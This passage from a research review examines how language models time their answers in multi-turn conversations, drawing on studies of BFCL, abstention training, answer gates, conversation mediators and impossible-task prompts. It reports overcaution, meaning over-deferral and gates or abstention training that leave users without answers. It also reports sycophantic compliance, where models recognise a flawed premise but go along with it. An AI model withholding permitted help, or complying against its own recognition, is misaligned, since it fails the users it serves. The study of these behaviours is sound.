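Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found a similar problem in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a prominent ranking of how well models use software tools. Its multi-turn part has 800 tasks. In half of them, there is one turn where either the user leaves out a necessary value or a necessary tool is unavailable. Under BFCL's own task definition, the model should ask a question at that point, but the scoring program skips the turn. The user's next message, which is scripted, supplies whatever was missing.

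In one of these tasks, the user wants to buy a stock but doesn't name it. Neither guessing nor asking affects the model's score at that turn, although a wrong purchase may cause it to fail a later check. If the model asks which stock and then asks the user to confirm it before placing the order, the script contains no reply, and the model fails the whole task because it made no tool call where the reference solution has one. BFCL's maintainers did check the turn with the missing information for eight days in 2024, but then replaced this check with a test of whether the model performs correctly once it has the information.

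Liu and Han used BFCL's tasks to build a measure that counts both acting too early and waiting needlessly. Each incomplete task has a complete version with the same conversation up to the turn where something is missing. In 223 pairs, they checked whether the model tried to change something at that turn, for example by placing an order. It should do so in the complete version and hold back in the incomplete one. Always acting and always asking both give an average score of 50%.

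| Model and instruction (%) | Acted when information was complete | Held back when something was missing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no added instruction | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.4, instruction not to ask | 97.8 | 65.9 | 81.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B, no added instruction | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B, instruction to ask before guessing | 95.1 | 70.9 | 83.0 |

GPT-5.4 failed to act in about one in six cases where it had everything it needed. The instruction not to ask nearly eliminated this error, but it also made the model act more often when information was missing. The average didn't change by a statistically significant amount. Even so, GPT-5.4's official BFCL score rose by 13.5 points on tasks missing a value, 16 on tasks missing a tool, and 23.5 on complete tasks.

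Liu and Han examined the 83 tasks that GPT-5.4 failed without the instruction and passed with it. In about 55% of those failures, the model asked a question, received the information, and then failed to make a necessary tool call at a later turn. This shows that over-deferral also affects a recent, capable model. The instruction also banned refusals and told the model to keep working, so we can't attribute the gain to the ban on questions alone.

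The Gemma-4-31B result matters more for waiting instructions. Asking before guessing improved its average by 4.5 points, even though BFCL's default prompt for Gemma already tells it to point out missing values. Yet its official score fell in three of BFCL's four categories and rose by only half a point in the other. A waiting instruction can improve a model's decisions while lowering its benchmark score. But some lost points reflect real failures to help the user, such as not calculating the profit after the user has given all the figures for Josh's house.

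### How much over-deferral a model can afford

*Found in Conversation* measured over-deferral in models that had not been told to wait. In between 5.0% and 22.2% of conversations, the model did not try to answer after the user had revealed everything. It may have answered earlier in some of these conversations. For example, a model can guess Josh's profit in the second turn, get it wrong, and then end the conversation by asking about taxes.

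A simple formula shows how many unanswered conversations would cancel out the benefit of waiting. Let d be the share of conversations that end without an answer, and q the share of the remaining conversations that the model gets right. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = (1 − d) × q.

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy is 71.5% with a single message and 44.7% in sharded conversations without a waiting instruction. Suppose that waiting restores single-message accuracy whenever the model eventually answers, so q is also 71.5%. Waiting then helps only if (1 − d) × 71.5 is greater than 44.7, so d, the share of conversations in which the model never answers, must be below about 37%. Accuracy under the waiting rule was 31.3%, which would correspond to a d of about 56%.

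The next table shows the same calculation for all five models. The first column of figures contains measured rates of over-deferral, and the other columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Unanswered without an instruction (measured) | Break-even point for d | d that would explain the score under the waiting rule | d that would explain the score with the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
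| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.7% | 35% | 51% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.2% | 37% | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0% | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.4% | 34% | 25% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 13.1% | 32% | 24% | 24% |

A model's accuracy in sharded conversations is so low that it could leave almost a third of them unanswered and still get as many right as it does without the instruction to wait, provided its answers were as accurate as when it gets everything in a single message. If it left half of them unanswered, it would get fewer right even with that accuracy.

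*Found in Conversation* doesn't report d under either prompt, so over-deferral is a likely but unmeasured cause of the losses. The calculated shares are also probably too high, because they assume that q equals single-message accuracy. Without an instruction, Llama-3.1-8B was right in only about 57% of the conversations where it didn't over-defer. If q were also 57% under the waiting rule, the model's score would imply a d of about 46%, still twice the 22% measured without an instruction.

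Alternatively, the rule may not have changed d. In that case, the model's accuracy in the remaining conversations must have fallen from 57% to about 40%, perhaps because the rule interfered with its calculations or because it kept guessing. Counting the conversations without a final answer under each prompt would show whether d changed.

The measured rates of over-deferral don't reliably predict which models a waiting instruction will harm. The two Llama models over-deferred most without an instruction and lost a lot of accuracy with one. But Qwen2.5-7B rarely over-deferred and still lost accuracy, while OLMo-2-13B and Phi-4 over-deferred more often than Qwen and gained accuracy.

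### Gates that block too many answers

*Found in Conversation* tests two gates, each of which uses a judge to decide at every turn whether the model may answer. The gates mostly did more harm than the prompts. The figures in brackets are changes from the score without a gate.

| Model (maths, % correct) | No gate | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Model as its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.2 | 28.5 (−10.7) | 30.7 (−8.5) |
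| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 36.8 (−7.9) | 4.4 (−40.3) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9 | 45.6 (−13.3) | 37.7 (−21.2) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 54.4 | 37.9 (−16.5) | 30.0 (−24.4) |
| Phi-4 | 61.2 | 42.5 (−18.7) | 63.0 (+1.8) |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, all five models did worse. When the models judged for themselves, only Phi-4 improved, and its gain was small enough to be chance. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than one in twenty problems.

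Over-deferral explains the losses more convincingly for a gate than for the prompts. A gate gives the model no new reason to guess, and if it wrongly lets an answer through, the model does what it would probably have done without the gate. Large losses therefore most likely come from answers the gate blocked, including ones the model should have given at the end.

The formula supports this explanation. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the scores correspond to a d between 46% and 54% for all five models, even though their accuracies differ widely. This would happen if the judge blocked about half of the final answers regardless of the model. However, the paper doesn't report how often either type of judge returned NO.

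For Llama-3.1-8B as its own judge, the same calculation gives a d of about 94%. The model often answers too early when it talks to a user, but it was apparently far too strict when its only job was to judge the information. Its verdicts can't have been much use for deciding when to answer, because it nearly always returned NO, whether or not the conversation was complete.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

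Training can also make a model wait too much. Li and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning. In most training conversations, the user reveals a complete problem piece by piece, and the model gets a point if its last answer is correct. In the others, the conversation stops while some pieces are still missing, and the model gets a point if its last reply contains the word "Abstain". Earlier replies aren't rewarded directly, but they stay in the conversation and can make the last answer better or worse.

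The second reward is meant to counter the incentive to guess. By default, one in ten training conversations was incomplete. Training began with complete problems in a single message, then moved to problems split into two pieces, and gradually to five. The model advanced each time its average reward reached 80% of its level on the single-message problems.

Li and colleagues report two measures, averaged over maths, code, database queries and tool calls. The conversation score is accuracy in sharded conversations as a percentage of single-message accuracy. The abstention score is the percentage of deliberately incomplete conversations in which the model indicates that it can't answer yet. GPT-4o judged whether a reply indicated this, and agreed with human labels on 92% of replies from one untrained model and 97% from its trained version.

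Training raised the conversation score of Qwen3-8B from 62.6 to 75.1 and its abstention score from 33.5 to 73.4. The training problems covered only maths and code, but accuracy on sharded database queries also rose, from 46.1% to 63.2%. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model to imitate responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro. This raised its abstention score to 49.0 but left its conversation score almost unchanged at 62.7, so better abstention alone didn't make the model better at finishing sharded tasks.

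The researchers then varied the share of incomplete conversations in the training of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Conversation score | Abstention score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| No incomplete conversations | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% incomplete | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 20% incomplete | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 30% incomplete | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 40% incomplete | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 50% incomplete | 27.4 | 92.8 |

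A small amount of practice at abstaining improved both scores. As the share rose from 10% to 50%, the abstention score rose from 68.4 to 92.8, but the conversation score fell from 71.9 to 27.4. Li and colleagues explain that abstaining is much easier to learn than solving problems, so with too many incomplete conversations the model starts to abstain on every request. If the answers it still gave were as accurate as its answers to single messages, a conversation score of 27.4 would mean that it left about 73% of complete conversations unanswered.

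A program that replied "Abstain" to everything would get an abstention score of 100, and a developer who looked only at that score would choose the worst of these trained models.

The version trained without incomplete conversations is also relevant to the idea that models answer early because training rewards each reply separately. It was rewarded only for the last answer of a whole conversation, yet its abstention score fell below that of the untrained model. Rewarding the final outcome was evidently not enough to teach it to abstain. However, its training conversations always ended with complete information, so abstaining at the end would never have been rewarded.

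In *Found in Conversation*, models also tended to over-defer after learning from examples of deferral. After a further training stage, only 0.9% to 3.3% of conversations ended without a final answer, so a model can avoid guessing without over-deferring.

### What questions cost the user

Unnecessary questions take up the user's time even if the model eventually answers correctly. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) penalizes such questions in its scoring. A model receives an ambiguous question and can ask up to five questions of its own. It earns one point for identifying what the user means, and loses points for the length of its replies and for unhelpful questions, including any it asks after the meaning is clear.

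K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, identified the right meaning 74.5% of the time and used about four question turns per conversation. GPT-4.1 succeeded 79.3% of the time with about 1.2, so K2-Think's extra questions didn't lead to a higher success rate. K2-Think scored −4.24 overall and GPT-4.1 scored 0.66, but most of that difference comes from the length of K2-Think's text, not its extra questions.

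Two prompts intended to improve how models clarify requests had little effect in the two models that Ta and colleagues tested, changing the success rate by less than 2 percentage points and the overall score by at most about 0.02. The user's behaviour had a larger effect. When the simulated user gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash used almost twice as many turns to ask questions, and its success rate fell from 71.1% to 67.1%. A model that insists on complete information may therefore take the longest to help users who have the most trouble providing that information.

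Questions can also change how carefully people check the answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, ran an experiment with 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as planning a trip or choosing a flat. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it answered, and answered the others immediately. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke one of the stated requirements.

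For example, one task was to choose a smart lock and have it working within a week. The assistant asked whether the person wanted to install it themselves. A faulty answer matched the person's preference but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| Result | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
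| Accepted the answer unchanged, all answers | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted the answer unchanged, correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted the answer unchanged, faulty answers | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better, were more satisfied, and saw less need to double-check its answers. Their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. Some of the increase in acceptance was justified, because the answers matched their preferences and they had less reason to ask for changes. But matching their preferences doesn't justify accepting an answer that misses a deadline.

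After the assistant asked questions, people accepted faulty answers more often when the error was in a part of the decision it had asked about, such as the installation of the lock (60%), than when it was in another part (43%). They were also less likely to point out the error (23% against 37%). A question about one detail may make people think the assistant has dealt with everything related to it.

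Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the personalised answers, since everyone who answered questions then got personalised answers. The decisions had no real consequences for the participants, who might have checked more carefully before spending their own money. Participants rated the effort of answering as low, at 2.8 on a seven-point scale, but each question only required a choice between two options. An assistant that asks for another missing detail after every message could be much more tiresome.

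## Whether waiting restores the right answer

A model that never answered too early or waited longer than it needed to could still get the answer wrong, because it would have to combine facts from several messages, usually with its own earlier replies in between. In several experiments, researchers either controlled when a model answered or altered its earlier replies. The results give a rough idea of how much of the lost accuracy better timing could restore.

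### Gates with perfect timing

Kamiński and colleagues used their labels for each turn, answerable or not yet answerable, to build a gate that is never wrong about when the model has enough information to answer. Until then, this true-label gate adds an instruction to each user message to ask one question about the most important missing fact. After that, the model replies as usual.

They compared it with three other gates that add the same instruction at different times. The hidden-state gate uses the classifiers they had trained on conversations. The random gate adds the instruction as often as the hidden-state gate, but at random turns. The end-of-script gate keeps the model asking until the user has no facts left to give, even if the answer doesn't depend on the last ones. They also tested consolidation by adding a message just before the final answer.

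| Condition (% of conversations with a correct result) | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Ministral-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 | 67.0 |
| Random gate | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 | 48.3 |
| Hidden-state gate | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 | 70.3 |
| True-label gate | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 | 73.1 |
| Consolidation | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 | 78.7 |
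| End-of-script gate | 82.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 91.5 | 80.2 |

The true-label gate raised the average by 6 points. Gemma gained 15 points, Granite 8 and Ministral 5, but Qwen3.5 lost 4, even though the gate uses much better information than any system prompt could. The gate doesn't quite guarantee perfect waiting, because a model sometimes answers even when told to ask.

Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the main remaining weakness is how the models use the clarifications they receive. The models also asked some questions that none of the user's remaining facts could answer. With the hidden-state gate, 62% to 77% of conversations contained at least one such question.

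Bad timing lowers scores far more than good timing raises them. The random gate cut scores by 6 to 25 points compared with no intervention, probably in part because it sometimes made the model ask a question in the last turn, so the conversation ended without an answer.

The end-of-script gate did best on average, but it requires the number of facts the user still has to give, which no deployed system has. It should differ from the true-label gate only when the user gives facts that the answer doesn't need. It may do better because those facts still help the model, for example by confirming something it would otherwise have to assume. Or a model that answers before the user's last message may change a correct answer to a wrong one when it replies to that message. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

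Consolidation is the most informative comparison because it does nothing to stop the model from answering early. It still beat the true-label gate by 12 points for Qwen3.5 and 14 for Granite, and came within 3 points of it for the other two models. For Qwen3.5 and Granite, seeing all the facts together evidently mattered more than waiting for them. The study doesn't report how the models do when they get the whole request in a single message, so we can't tell what share of the total loss either method recovered.

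Any benefit from asking questions also depends on whether the user answers them. When Kamiński and colleagues tested models with a user who only followed a script and ignored questions, Qwen3.5 scored 59.6 with the hidden-state gate and 75.9 without it, while Granite scored 49.2 with the gate and 58.9 without it.

### Whether premature answers cause the loss

Some premature answers got past the hidden-state gate. Conversations with a premature answer ended with the correct answer about as often as those without one, differing by at most 4 points for every model. Usually the model revised its answer when the remaining facts arrived, as Qwen3.5 did when Maria mentioned the muffins she was donating.

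This seems to contradict the correlation Laban and colleagues found between early first attempts and low scores, but several differences between the studies could explain both results.

Task difficulty could explain why early answers score lower, since hard requests may also invite early guesses. Laban and colleagues also averaged over code and maths. If models attempt an answer earlier in code, and code is harder for them, early answers will score lower even if timing has no effect.

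The scoring also differs, because Kamiński and colleagues let every conversation run to its end and so avoided the bias that can come from stopping at the first correct answer.

The two groups of conversations also contain different kinds of premature answers. In Laban and colleagues' earliest group, the model answered when it had little more than the goal of the task. In the gated conversations, the model had often asked a question or two first and received the facts from the simulated user. The gate also becomes less likely to block an answer as a conversation goes on. In the muffin example, its estimate of the probability that information was missing fell from 99.5% to 79% and then to 35%, which was low enough to allow an answer. By then Qwen3.5 had three of the four facts, so it had only one thing to correct. A model that answers after the first message may have to discard several invented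 details, so the 4-point difference probably understates the harm of answering that early.

But even without a gate, a model that answers prematurely can still end with the right answer. Ministral answered prematurely in 92% of its conversations but still ended 81.1% of all its conversations correctly. Only 8% had no premature answer, so at least 73% of all its conversations had one and ended correctly.

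The true-label gate gives better evidence about causes than either correlation, because it alters the timing of the model's answers within the same set of conversations. The changes, from −4 to +15 points, suggest that premature answers cause some of the failures, at least for Gemma and Granite. But the gate also makes the model ask questions, so a gain could come from a better-targeted question rather than from the absence of a guess.

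### How earlier replies affect later ones

A model rereads the whole conversation before each reply, including its own earlier replies. To measure the effect of this, Li and colleagues took completed sharded conversations from the five models whose losses they had compared. They replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages as they were, and had the model write the last reply again. The edited conversation looks as if the model had waited until the end to answer.

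Across 2,973 conversations, silent waiting raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.7, a gain of 2.7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 4.1). The same five models lost an average of 18.6 points when a request arrived in pieces, so silent waiting recovered only about 15% of the loss.

The average effect was small, but some individual effects were large, in both directions. Tool-call scores rose by 22.3 points, and all five models improved on that task. Code scores fell by 13.3 points, and the effects on the other four tasks were much smaller. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points over all tasks, while the other four models gained.

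Li and colleagues don't explain why code suffered. Earlier drafts of a program may contain useful work that the model would otherwise have built on. With the hint, GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern, improving at code and getting worse at tool calls. Asking questions and staying silent are both ways of waiting, but they apparently affect the final answer differently.

In the tasks with right or wrong answers, deleting the replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model can write a different answer when it tries again. Li and colleagues tested this on 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had done worse than when given the whole request. Deleting the replies improved the score by 35.8 points more than just regenerating the last reply did. Because they chose only conversations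 that had gone wrong, the effect on ordinary conversations would be much smaller.

Shortening the conversation doesn't explain the gain either. In a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 when the replacement was the single word.

The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version, and let the model continue. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. But each conversation had about six replies to replace, and any of those reruns could have done better by chance. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more, only 43 came out the same way all three times.

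A comparison with unedited reruns of Qwen3-14B gives a more cautious estimate. Of 219 single replacements, 57 led to a better result than the rerun, 35 to a worse one and 127 to the same one, for an average gain of 8.5 points. Whether removing a reply helped had almost nothing to do with how recent it was, so a simple rule such as dropping the oldest replies would not work well.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues ran a similar test in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), using the 103 sharded maths problems with GPT-5.2 and three open models. They replaced each earlier reply with a short placeholder during the conversation, and accuracy partly recovered. In some of the original conversations, the model had invented a detail and carried it through to the final answer. In others, the model had concluded that the problem was impossible because of a faulty argument from an earlier turn.

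They also looked at real chats, which are more varied than sharded problems. In one, a user asked for code to group data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model copied a setting from its UMAP code, which caused a bug in the new version. A language model judged that GPT-5.2 made errors of this kind, relying too heavily on an earlier reply, in 14.3% of 729 turns and 39.3% of 150 conversations.

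When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 errors they retested disappeared. They take this as evidence that the content of the replies, rather than the length of the conversation, causes the errors. That is probably right, but the test was easy to pass because a model can't copy a faulty setting from a reply that no longer contains it.

However, deleting all of the model's replies isn't a good general remedy, because users often refer back to them. For example, a user might ask for references and then report that the second one doesn't work. In the real chats, deleting all the replies lowered quality somewhat, but replacing each with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping it in full.

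### Putting the facts back together

Models can also overlook some of the user's messages. In Laban and colleagues' summary task, the user supplies new documents in every message and the model cites the ones it uses. After eight messages, 20% of the citations were to documents from the last message and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. The models rewrote their summaries at every turn, so they may have neglected the middle documents or kept too much of their first draft.

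Laban and colleagues tried two kinds of consolidation to remedy this. What they call a recap lists all the pieces once at the end, while a snowball repeats the earlier pieces in every message. The scores are averages across code, database queries, maths and tool calls.

| Model | One piece per turn | Snowball | Recap | All pieces in one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
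| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 | 90.9 |

The recap recovered about half of the gap for both models (47% for GPT-4o-mini and 55% for GPT-4o), and the snowball version recovered less (34% and 19%, respectively). Repeating the facts helps, even though neither version stops the model from answering early.

The recap results also suggest how much of the loss each fault causes. The final message contains the same list as the single-message test, so the model no longer has to collect the facts from different turns. The main remaining difference is the conversation above that list, including the model's own wrong attempts. GPT-4o gained 17.5 points from having the facts together but was still 14.3 points below its single-message accuracy, perhaps because of those earlier attempts.

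This division is only rough, because the recap also gives the model another try and tells it that its previous answers were wrong, which can help even if the list doesn't. Developers also can't easily use the recap in a real product, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. The snowball version avoids that problem but recovers less.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is really what follows an early answer, not the early answer itself. A model that has learned to be helpful makes a reasonable guess about what a typical user would want. If the user then adds the next detail without correcting the guess, the model may take that as agreement. For example, if a model assumes that Josh's repairs were free and the user replies with the 150% rise, the model may treat the free repairs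 as settled.

They express this as a formula. Let C be the conversation so far, I what the user wants, and R the model's reply. Then

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C),

where the sum runs over everything the user might want. The first factor is how likely the model is to give a certain reply once it knows what the user wants, and the second is how well it works out what that is. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models improve mainly at the first. No model can recover information that the user has left out, so it falls back on what an average user would mean.

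That argument is convincing in the middle of a conversation but not at the end. By the last turn of a sharded conversation, the user has stated everything, so any remaining error comes from misreading the conversation. A better or differently trained model could, in principle, read it correctly.

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose also depends on the conversation containing the necessary information. A second language model, the mediator, rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the assistant then answers without seeing the old conversation. Another model derived the mediator's rules from five examples per task by comparing a failed conversation with the complete version of the same request. One rule is to collect numbers and details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies.

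| Model (average of four tasks) | Pieces over several turns | With the mediator | Whole request at once | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 92.7 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 60.8 | 81.9 | 94.7 | 62% |

The mediator deals with both faults, since it gathers the facts and removes the old replies. It recovered more than half of the gap in all three models without making any of them wait. A plain summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 54.7, and Mem0, a system that stores facts about the user and looks them up later, raised it to 56.5. Evidently the rewritten request has to make clear how the facts fit together as well as supply them.

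These results may somewhat overstate how well the mediator works. Liu and colleagues put the pieces into a logical order, while Laban and colleagues allow any order after the first. The mediator also learned its rules from the same simulated user it later served. Liu and colleagues give the example of a rule that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution is not satisfied with it. This is a safe assumption about a simulated user who never approves anything, but many real users move on without comment when they are happy with an answer.

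A version that works during ordinary chats seems feasible. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that condenses the conversation in the background and selects what to keep. The paper reports that the system narrowed the gap across 13 models and cut the text of ten-turn conversations by up to 72%.

### Training a model on its own single-message answers

These remedies all change the model's input, whereas *Found in Conversation* changes the model itself. Its results allow a rough comparison between learning to wait and learning to use what the user has said.

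The first training stage teaches the model to put off answering until the last reply of each example conversation. That reply is a correct answer, usually one the same model wrote when it received all the pieces as a bullet list.

The second stage is called self-distillation. In ordinary distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns to imitate a stronger one (the teacher). Here both start from the same model. The teacher is better only because it sees the problem in a single message. Each training step works as follows:

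1. The researchers take a maths problem in two forms, as separate pieces and as a bullet list of the same pieces.
2. The student receives the pieces one at a time and writes its own reply to each message except the last.
3. The teacher, which is the original model and never changes, receives the bullet list and writes a full solution.
4. Both models go through the teacher's solution word by word. At each point they give a probability for every possible next word, the teacher with the bullet list in front of it and the student with its whole conversation.
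5. The training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The early replies affect what the student reads, but the training does not grade them.

The measure of distance in the last step is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over all the words of the solution. If p is the teacher's set of probabilities, q is the student's and m is the average of the two, then

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m),

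where KL(p‖m) is the sum of p × ln(p/m) over all possible next words. Suppose the next word is Josh's profit, and the teacher gives 90% to $70,000 and 10% to $120,000, while the student gives 30% and 70%. The divergence is then about 0.21. If the student moves to 80% and 20%, it falls to about 0.01, and it reaches zero when the two agree.

The student therefore gets a correction at every word of the solution, and the two models have exactly the same facts. It learns to answer after a conversation as it would have answered a single message. A stronger teacher is no substitute for this method. Ordinary distillation from the larger Llama-3.1-8B lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on sharded problems from 39.2% to 30.7%.

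The next table shows how each part of the training affected Llama-3.1-8B. The last column compares the gains with the original 26.8-point gap between sharded problems and single messages.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy on sharded maths | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | – |
| Deferral examples only | 55.6% | 41% |
| Both stages, with ready-made early replies | 60.0% | 57% |
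| Both stages, with the student's own early replies | 71.7% | 101% |

Learning to defer recovered about two fifths of the loss, and the second stage recovered the rest. Training the student with its own early replies worked much better than training it with ready-made deferrals, because the conversations it handles in use will contain its own replies.

The 41% is a rough estimate of what waiting can repair. It may be too high, because the deferral examples also contain correct final answers, from which the model can learn how to finish a conversation. It may also be too low, because the model tended to over-defer after the first stage but rarely after the second. Part of the second stage's gain therefore probably comes from the model answering when it should, which is also a matter of timing. The paper doesn't report the rate of over-deferral after the first stage alone, so the two effects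 can't be separated.

Other evidence also suggests that waiting repairs less than half of the loss. Silent waiting restored about 15% of it when Li and colleagues tested larger models on six kinds of task. When Qwen3-8B learned to abstain by imitating another model, its performance in complete sharded conversations hardly changed. These figures won't apply to every model, but most models would probably remain well below their single-message accuracy even if a system prompt made them wait perfectly.

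The full training improved accuracy for all five models in the study. Both Llama models reached their original single-message accuracy, and the other three closed 75% to 82% of the gap. Four of the five also wrote 17% to 33% less text per conversation, mostly because they stopped writing long solutions based on guesses. However, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 7.6 points lower after training on problems given as a bullet list.

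The skill carried over to other tasks after a little extra training on final answers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 31.4% to 62.0% on sharded database queries and from 45.0% to 84.9% on tool calls, close to its original single-message accuracy of 65.4% and 89.6%. Some of the other models exceeded their original single-message accuracy because the extra training also taught them the strict format that the tool-call test requires. Better handling of conversations therefore cannot explain all of the improvement on these tasks.

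All five models are small, and it is unknown whether the same training would help a leading model as much. The simulated user is also unusually cooperative and never changes the goal or takes anything back. In a small additional test, the user first gave false values and corrected them later. The trained Llama-3.1-8B solved 69.5% of these conversations, compared with 71.0% on the same 20 problems without the false values. This is encouraging, but the simulated user corrected every mistake, which real people often fail to do.

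## Where a prompt does help, and how to test one

Prompts that tell a model to wait have worked poorly in conversations, but prompts that make it stop and check have worked much better on single messages. This suggests that a stop-and-check prompt is worth trying when the model has a single message to answer.

### A system prompt for unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, alongside questions that it should. In the opening example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. A model counts as abstaining if it says it doesn't know, asks for clarification or points out what is wrong with the question.

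The study measures recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains) and precision (the share of its abstentions that are justified). A small Llama model judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

The researchers then tried a long system prompt that describes when to abstain. The model should reply "I don't know" if the evidence is insufficient, and ask for clarification instead of answering if a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a false assumption. The prompt also includes the model's knowledge cutoff date and an instruction not to offer personal opinions.

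With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained on more of the unanswerable questions, and precision did not fall significantly. The reasoning models had more room to improve. Without the prompt, s1.1's recall averaged 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5-32B, the model it was built from. When asked only "How many bolts in total does it take?", s1.1 assumed the question was about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered one million.

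A prompt can cause more wrongful refusals even if precision stays the same. For example, if it raises a model's correct abstentions from 500 to 700 while precision stays at 90%, wrongful refusals rise from about 56 to about 78. Kirichenko and colleagues found no significant drop in how often models answered answerable questions, so any increase in wrongful refusals was probably small. They recommend the prompt as a practical aid but doubt that it fixes the models' poor reasoning about uncertainty.

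### Checking whether a task is possible

Some requests are complete but impossible to carry out. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres from home and asks whether to walk or drive. Models often recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there too. The researchers wrote 1,145 requests with a similar trap, most full of distracting numbers. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kg of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost.

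A judge model sorted the replies, and the study reports four measures:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Trap avoidance rate | Requests where the model identifies the impossible premise and declines the task |
| Hard fail rate | Requests where the model carries out the task without questioning the premise |
| Sycophantic compliance rate | Requests where the model recognises the problem but complies anyway |
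| Sycophancy index | Sycophantic compliance as a share of the failures in which the model recognised the problem at some point |

Without any added instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding 54.8% of the traps. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 avoided 27.1%, and in 44.0% of cases it recognised the problem but complied anyway.

The researchers tested three short instructions on GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first tells the model to check whether the tools, materials and conditions make the task possible, and to stop if they don't. The second requires a one-sentence verdict, feasible or infeasible, before anything else. The third warns that the question may hide an impossible premise. The table includes a new run without an instruction for comparison. The gains in brackets are calculated from unrounded rates.

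| Instruction | GLM-5.1, traps avoided | GLM-5.1, hard fails | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, traps avoided | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, hard fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 27.1% | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| Check the conditions | 57.4% (+31.4) | 0.4% | 42.5% (+29.2) | 5.0% |
| Verdict first | 43.8% (+17.8) | 0.2% | 32.1% (+18.7) | 1.2% |
| Warning | 47.8% (+21.8) | 5.1% | 34.7% (+21.3) | 12.2% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the prompts trigger a check that the models could already do. They took cases in which four models had recognised the trap but complied, and asked them only about the physical fact, such as whether a funnel can hold sand. The models gave the right verdict at least 90% of the time. This test is rather easy, since it presents the correct statement and asks whether it is true, so a model inclined to agree would pass. Better evidence is that hard fails nearly disappeared, even though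 none of the three prompts points out the specific problem.

However, a model that makes the check may not act on it. With the best prompt, GLM-5.1 almost never failed outright, but it avoided only 57.4% of the traps. The remaining 42% must be mostly replies that recognised the problem and complied anyway, plus any refusals without a proper explanation.

The verdict-first instruction, which resembles a readiness prefix, had the smallest gains for both models. Wu and colleagues suggest that its rigid format sometimes leads the model to give a perfunctory verdict that doesn't affect the rest of its reply. Every request contained a trap, so the study didn't measure how often these prompts would make a model object to an ordinary, feasible task.

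### Reminders and required evidence

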